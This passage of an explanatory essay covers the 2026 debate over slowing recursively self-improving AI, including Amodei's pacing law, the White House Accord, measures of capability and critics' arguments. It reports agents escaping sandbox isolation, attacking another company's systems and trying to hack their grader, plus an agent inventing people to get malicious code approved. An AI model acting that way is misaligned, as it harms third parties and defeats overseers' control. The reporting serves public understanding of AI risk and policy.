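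This made the company's restraint depend on a system that nobody had built. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown, and that Amodei seemed to want to keep going at full speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* welcomed the warning but argued that the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

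Amodei was already asking for stricter law, though not for a slower pace. His company had previously supported mainly transparency laws such as California's SB 53, arguing that nobody yet knew which risks to regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he now wanted governments to treat the most capable models, known as frontier models, rather like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

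On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like Anthropic in June, they wanted to create a way to slow development.

By 12 September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims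 could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A slowdown is worthwhile only if people can use the extra time to make AI safer. When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought researchers could do little with the time, because the models at the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any serious way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment research, testing and understanding what happens inside models.

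This is a good reason to think that time is worth more now than it was in 2023, but it leaves open how much time is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that even with AI helping them, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks they need many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

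According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed his September proposal, although Hassabis added that the details needed work.

### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles.

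1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has.
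4. A waiting period would separate the completion of a much more capable model from its use in building the next one.
5. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Most product law applies when a company sells something. These rules would apply earlier, which makes sense for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor without any customer using it.

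Embedded evaluators are meant to check whether companies keep the other rules. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, which an auditor reading a finished report cannot easily do. Anthropic committed to this step in September, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

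Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, called the commitment excellent but argued that companies had not fully kept it. They have let evaluators in, but they have trade secrets to protect and found real employee-like access expensive and annoying. He also worried that a company could satisfy risk-assessment requirements only on paper. He pointed out that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another that it treated as the real one.

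The fifth principle would slow development directly, but it is the least specific. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power, while Lifland would rather cap the computing that companies may use for AI research. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects endless disputes over which ones are dangerous because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap is easier to check, though it would also slow research that poses little danger. Lifland's colleagues Westover and Sheffield object to approving models case by case for much the same reason.

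Amodei wants a law because he thinks a single company that behaved badly could put the public at risk even if most behaved well, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He would have federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed that law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

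### How the waiting period would work

Amodei wants to prevent full RSI, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He does not want to prohibit the ways companies already use AI to improve AI. The waiting period is his way of separating the two.

For 60 to 90 days after it finishes training a model significantly more capable than its last one, a company could not use the new model to make future frontier models more capable. For instance, it could not have the model design experiments for its successor or write the code to train it. The company could still use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

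The wait would give evaluators time to test each new model before it influenced the next one. If they found that it sabotaged certain tasks, they would have only one faulty model to deal with. Without the wait, the company could put the model to work on its successor the day training ended. The successor might be half built before the evaluators finished testing, and the fault might already have spread to its training data.

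How much this slows a company down depends on how much the new model would have helped. Let w be the length of the wait, and let s_old and s_new be the speed of research with the old and new models. During the wait, the company works at the old speed. It then needs the following number of days to make up for the lost work:

delay = w × (1 − s_old / s_new)

With a 75-day wait, if the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it, the delay is 75 × (1 − 2/3), or 25 days. If the new model makes research 20 times faster, the delay is about 68 days. The rule therefore delays research only a little when each model is slightly better at research than the last, and more when the jumps are large, which is sensible for a speed limit. But the delay can never exceed the length of the wait, because people and older models can continue the research during that time.

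Lifland made a more detailed estimate with his group's forecasting model. He assumed the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model, however small. Under those assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with a lot of uncertainty. He supports the proposal as a first step but wants a longer wait.

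Lifland calls his assumption about coverage generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many improvements, none significant by itself. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each model with one from months earlier, rather than with the version just before it.

The exemption for safety work is hard to define, but it is necessary because the newest model may be the best tool for finding faults in itself or in older models. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its practice tasks to make future models better aligned, and the same changes could easily make them more capable. An embedded evaluator might be able to tell whether a project mainly served safety or capability, whereas an outside regulator would have to rely on the company's description.

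The waiting period also ends after 90 days unless the agency extends it, whether or not anyone has understood the model. A company could do very little testing in that time. The waiting period would therefore keep people meaningfully involved only if combined with the other principles, especially mandatory testing and the power to block internal use.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic will try a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately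 starting work on the next generation.

Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but probably not for people to investigate a surprising result. The company also decides for itself which models the rule covers. Amodei described the 14 days and his other voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also sees some value in the practice this would give them.

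Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. According to Mathur, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

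Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It may well be substantial for a company that fears losing customers, but Lifland thinks it would do much less to slow AI progress. In his model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while a training run is on hold, so the company can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

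OpenAI held back a model before Anthropic did. The Indian Express reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before its limited release, and that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses show that companies can slow down without a law, but each company chose its own pause and could end it at any time.

### What the White House Accord requires

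The main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes four layers of controls that each company agreed to adopt:

- monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and making sure that they do not hack other systems
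- giving an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- appointing an independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could run very different checks and both comply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

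None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or what it may use AI to build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The outside auditor is similar, but the companies did not promise it employee-like access.

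### OpenAI's proposed limits and how to measure them

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

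This is close to Amodei's fifth principle, except that the limits would begin as an agreement between companies. Both plans need a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Shortly before, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*, OpenAI had published the perplexity over time of its base models, which have finished pretraining but had no further training.

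To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each of the N tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

If a model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can suddenly go from failing an exam to passing it. But someone would have to use other tests to establish where human ability lies on this scale before using perplexity to limit how far AI exceeds people.

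Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. This is a serious problem, because a company can make a base model far more useful through further training and a better scaffold without changing the base model's score.

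Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. A law or agreement that limited only prediction would give companies a strong reason to get their gains that way. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how training shapes aims, more reinforcement learning would make the danger worse. Perplexity still seems useful as one figure among several that companies publish, but much less suitable as the only test of whether a company has reached a limit.

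### Whether Anthropic can lead a slowdown

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

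Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", in his second essay twelve days later. He argues that if a leading company shows that careful development can succeed commercially, others will copy it to attract staff and customers. When new employees say they joined because of a safety practice, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but he says it has several times given up revenue and large parts of its lead to keep to its mission.

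Some of the criticism comes from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan also reports that the company's shares jumped on the news of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of caution, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much.

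Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages other companies both to adopt its safety practices and to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks this wouldn't be worth it even if it worked, because even the best current practices are far from adequate. He adds that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though Amodei thinks the effect is weaker.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to explain his view of a worldwide pause. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, applies mainly to a pause that those states do not join. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would count against a worldwide pause too. Amodei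 promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would find out in time to stop if he were wrong.

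## The case against the scenario and against regulating because of it

Amodei and the campaigners at MIRI disagree about how far the law should go, but both think self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Others reject the scenario or the proposed remedy, though not always both. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that AI may soon improve faster than ever before. He still opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, does not expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks full recursive self-improvement would be a good target for regulation.

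### Whether growth would keep accelerating

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that self-improving systems would then keep improving faster and faster until they were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

He argues that a claim this large needs a lot of evidence because fast growth often ends. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now about 8 billion. It is fair to demand strong evidence from anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, but that demand is a weaker answer to someone who only wants precautions against a small risk.

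Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law), but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad expects AIs that do research to meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. But chip makers kept up their pace by increasing their research effort, and a company can add AI researchers by running more copies, much faster than universities can train people. The outcome therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

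Bottlenecks are another obstacle. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work, the overall speed-up can never exceed 10, however fast AI makes that part. Thorstad points to steps such as mining materials and building factories, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight. He is probably right about that. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one, which is alarming for anyone who has to check the results. If AI can speed up 99% of the work, the limit rises to 100.

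Physical limits must also stop AI's growth eventually. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes chips overheat. But AI may far exceed human ability before it reaches these limits. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power.

Thorstad's last point is that computing power has grown much faster than what computers can do with it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are defined so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and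 a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially for several years, though whether it measures intelligence is debatable.

He then turns to two well-known defences of the explosion. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent designs, and gave Turing and the computer as an example. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the pattern would last. Nick Bostrom proposed a formula:

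rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, intelligence increases at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I². Intelligence then reaches infinity in a finite time, 18 months in Bostrom's example. Bostrom supported the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had sustained that trend. But the effort had risen enormously, so the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance goes up.

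These criticisms are good reasons to consider the explosion unproven, but they don't disprove it. They also date from before AI did much AI research. Thorstad discussed the subject again in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, but that was recorded in October 2025, before Anthropic published its figures on how much research Claude was leading.

Thorstad adds that people who fear extinction have more to prove if there is no explosion. Slower progress gives everyone else time to react, and a less powerful system may be unable to kill everyone. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not end humanity. The economist Noah Smith, however, doubts that the explosion matters so much. In his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam, he wrote that the AI of 2040 will look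 godlike with or without an explosion. Naam expects very fast progress but no explosion, because he estimates that the self-improvement loop is several times too weak to sustain itself.

### Whether intelligence works alone, and what it wants

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, doubts that a system can become vastly more intelligent just by redesigning itself. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of a 2017 essay: a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Chollet argues that people's surroundings currently limit their intelligence more than their brains do. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but expects it to fizzle out, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He gives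 science as an example.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputed the essay. One problem for Chollet is that brains matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns algebra. Another is that a language model starts with much of the culture he describes, and companies are giving it the tools. His argument works better against an isolated program than against thousands of agents with a laboratory's computers. Chollet still stresses how much AI relies on people. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job from 2022 from start to finish. That fits Anthropic's account of its own research, in which people still supervise Claude, but it leaves open how long AI will need supervision.

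Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to premise 5, about the system's aims. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people the drives to survive and dominate, and that intelligence alone does not produce them. On their view, a machine would have these drives only if somebody put them in. LeCun has since proposed building guardrails into a system's objectives.

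The usual answer is instrumental convergence. The wheat-breeding system in the earlier example needs no survival instinct to have a reason to avoid being switched off. The Hugging Face attack that alarmed Amodei partly supports both sides. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) recounts METR's investigation of the attack, which happened in July while OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking benchmark. METR found that 1,200 agents had got around their isolation from one another and that 700 of them joined the attack, looking for a way to cheat. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task, and ended their runs early, because the results would help the group. The agents showed little sign of a drive to survive, as LeCun would predict, but they still broke into another company's systems. The absence of such a drive is not very reassuring if dangerous behaviour doesn't require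 one.

### Whether ability becomes power

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor proposed the most influential alternative to the scenario. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from creating products and from people deciding to adopt them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which transformed the economy over decades as factories and homes changed to use it.

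Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between ability and power. A model that could run a bank has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the accounts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Governments, businesses and individuals therefore have many chances to set limits, and a system could not remove all of those limits by improving its own design.

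The main weakness of this argument is that self-improvement happens inside AI companies, which can start using a new model the day it is ready. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and so was an agent at Britain's AI Security Institute that, Moody reports, invented several people and used them to try to get a real programmer to approve malicious code. Neither incident required a customer to adopt anything first. But the agents in both cases could do harm only because they could reach the internet, so better access controls would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

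Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, took recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously but denied that it leads automatically to superintelligence. A company that announces RSI might mean only that a model proposed many small changes and a program kept the ones that worked, a method researchers have used for years. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects near-term RSI to help most with things a computer can check, such as a model's speed. Other limits, such as the time drug trials take, lie outside the laboratory, and chaos theory rules out an exact weather forecast a year ahead. He also expects people to become more capable as they use better AI.

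Narayanan said in the talk that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) recounts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), thinks AI research is much like mathematics, with many easy gains for a persistent and capable system. Narayanan could reply that a computer can check a proof, but that it is harder to check a decision about which problems are worth solving. That distinction still holds, but AI has turned out to be much better at checkable work than he suggested.

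Of these critics, Narayanan has shifted the most. In 2025 he and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 he said it held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an example. In September he wrote that Anthropic's figures did not show that an explosion was close, and that people would keep doing the work that is hard to define as a task. But he wrote that full RSI could end people's control over the process, and that regulating it was arguably more important and more practical than limiting computing power.

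### Years of self-improvement without a runaway

John Thickstun of Cornell takes a middle view. He told the Associated Press, in Fortune, that people fear recursive self-improvement largely because they fear it will lead to a runaway superintelligence. He considers the long-standing use of models to help build their successors a kind of recursive self-improvement, and so far it has not led to one.

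Ball calls this ordinary kind of RSI "weak recursion" and considers it normal in the history of technology. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. His "strong recursion" corresponds to full RSI, which as far as he knows no technology has achieved. He reads the recent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI as showing a lot of weak recursion and almost no strong recursion, because people still seem to choose and specify the tasks.

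That record is reassuring about AI as a research tool but much less informative about full RSI, because people did most of the important work in every past case. AI's share of that work is rising, and there may be no obvious moment when weak recursion becomes strong.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

AI companies benefit when people believe their products will soon be immensely powerful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) made this point two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A METR report commissioned by Anthropic estimated that the company was making about two years' worth of progress in one, and that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence for this because it might help competitors. Investors therefore had a dramatic number they could not check while Anthropic was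 aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick also saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's June essay, but "a lot of very sincere beliefs" as well, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) in the newsletter The Batch.

Many warnings come from people with no product to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Telling the Future reported. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

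This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are insincere, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. Former employees of AI companies also come from workplaces where these fears are common, and some took the job because they already had them. The most eminent scientists disagree too. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about this. The hype objection is a reason to discount company figures that outsiders can't check, but it has little bearing on evidence others have examined, such as the logs of the attack.

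### Who would gain from strict rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes an industry turning rules, or the agency that enforces them, to its own advantage. Suppose a rule requiring testing, audits and security cost every developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while a new company with $80 million could not afford it. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

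Amodei's plan avoids the simplest version of this problem because it covers only companies at or near the frontier, and it would slow Anthropic itself. But a small company would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it regulates or hope to. Capture is a real risk, but it is a better argument for careful drafting and independent staff than for having no law. Sacks's complaint fits the Sanders-Casar bill poorly, since a company gains little from rules that stop it from building its main product.

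Other critics worry about the power of a regulator that could inspect every leading model and decide who may build one. A government could use that power to favour its friends or watch its opponents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also object to limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that this approach is "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, and once somebody gets past it, there may be no other defence.

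Supporters of regulation can reply that leaving the companies alone also concentrates power, in a few unelected executives. Voters and courts can at least restrain an agency, though they may not do it very well if its decisions rest on secret tests that few judges could understand.

### What delay would cost

Ball stresses the benefits a ban would give up. A system that can design dangerous chemicals could also find new materials, and better biology could lead to new medicines. A ban would also harm safety, because every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its security and study alignment. This is a strong objection to banning all AI-assisted research, but it hardly affects Amodei's waiting period, which exempts safety work.

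How much harm a delay would do depends partly on the first debate. If Narayanan is right that clinical trials and slow adoption limit what AI can do for medicine, reaching a new capability six months later would harm patients fairly little. If AI could cure diseases within months of a breakthrough, many people would die because of a delay, but regulators would also have less time to react to such a fast-moving technology. It is hard to argue both that AI will change the world slowly and that a short pause would do great harm. A pause lasting decades would be different, since even slow benefits add up.

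Some critics also think fear of extinction takes attention from harms that people already suffer. Thorstad would rather see more work on bias, transparency and disruption to jobs, and he notes that belief in the singularity helped move charitable money away from global health. Legislators have limited time, but the same law can address both concerns. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, is useful whether an agent has attacked a company or a chatbot has given a teenager dangerous advice. Doubt about superintelligence is also not a reason to oppose rules for present harms. According to a review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

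### What the critics would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. Many of these defences already exist for other threats. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whether or not AI helped to write them. Hospitals can keep paper procedures for when their computers fail, and software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, but warn that those that don't pay for it will end up taking harsher and less effective measures.

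Resilience works best against attacks that people can survive and learn from. It would help less against the irreparable first failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Defences also take years to build, which is a problem if Christiano's forecast is even roughly right. Resilience may still be a good investment, and a government could fund it while slowing frontier AI development.

Liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause but let them decide how to prevent it. This suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The Batch's editors prefer rules on dangerous applications and want basic research to go as fast as possible. Under such rules, a hospital could not use a diagnostic system that had failed its tests. But a model that a company uses only to build its successor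 might not count as an application.

Several critics accept that this gap needs its own rule. Ball supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, along with audits and embedded evaluators. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, which is similar to Amodei's position. The harder question is how an inspector would recognise full RSI. A company might keep a researcher in charge of every project, but that researcher might approve hundreds of AI-written plans a day without understanding them. Ball says people must stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", but he does not explain how a regulator could tell the difference.

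## Can AI systems now learn continuously and change themselves?

The urgency of Ball's question depends on what AI systems can already do. Researchers have tested parts of the argument's first three premises, which are about AI absorbing knowledge, learning while in use and changing itself. Several of the most relevant experiments date from the autumn of 2026.

### What recorded knowledge leaves out

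The claim about absorbing knowledge has the most support. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a LessWrong essay, the leading models have taken in essentially the whole public internet. They score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which experts with doctorates score around 70%.

Most of this material records what people concluded, and much less records what they tried and what happened. A published cake recipe gives the baking time but seldom describes the earlier cakes that sank. A model can learn that recipe from text, but somebody has to bake a new recipe to find out how it turns out.

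In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can make AI competent at many things but not much better than people. They also argue that human data that could still improve a strong model is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. The rewards would be based on measurements, such as a pupil's exam results, instead of people's opinions of an answer. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

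*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human teaching becomes less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from corrections by people who are no better at the task. The paper describes systems that select their own training text, write their own practice examples, or act through tools and learn from the results. Of these methods, only acting through tools brings in facts that nobody has written down.

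Silver and Sutton also point out that a model trained on the writings of an earlier age would reason as people did then. For example, a model trained on texts from 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to test whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

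Passing the test would be strong evidence that a model can develop a major new theory from existing knowledge, although special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and other ingredients were already in print by 1911. A failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than from the years since, which would probably make the model weaker at everything.

If Dwarkesh Patel is right that AI research holds many easy gains for a persistent system, the scenario doesn't require an AI as brilliant as Einstein. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis from March, argued that people still fundamentally limit what models can do. People do still supply most of the data and methods, but the claim no longer fits mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that no one had been able to solve.

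### Why models forget

Learning during use is harder, mainly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier learning. Suppose a simple model predicts how many minutes late a delivery will be. It has one weight for rain and one for rush hour, and it adds up whichever apply. Its first examples all come from rainy rush hours, when the delay is 20 minutes, so training sets each weight to 10. The next examples come from rainy afternoons outside rush hour, when the delay is 15 minutes. Training raises the rain weight to 15 but leaves the rush-hour weight at 10, because that weight played no part in the new predictions. The model is now right about rainy afternoons, but it predicts 25 minutes for a rainy rush hour, which it used to get right.

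Weights of 15 and 5 would fit both situations, but nothing in the new examples pushes the model towards them. In general, a model that has to learn T tasks needs weights θ that keep the total error low:

total error = L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_T(θ)

where L₁ is the error on the first task, L₂ the error on the second, and so on. Training on the newest data reduces only the last term, and the others can rise without anything in the training to stop them.

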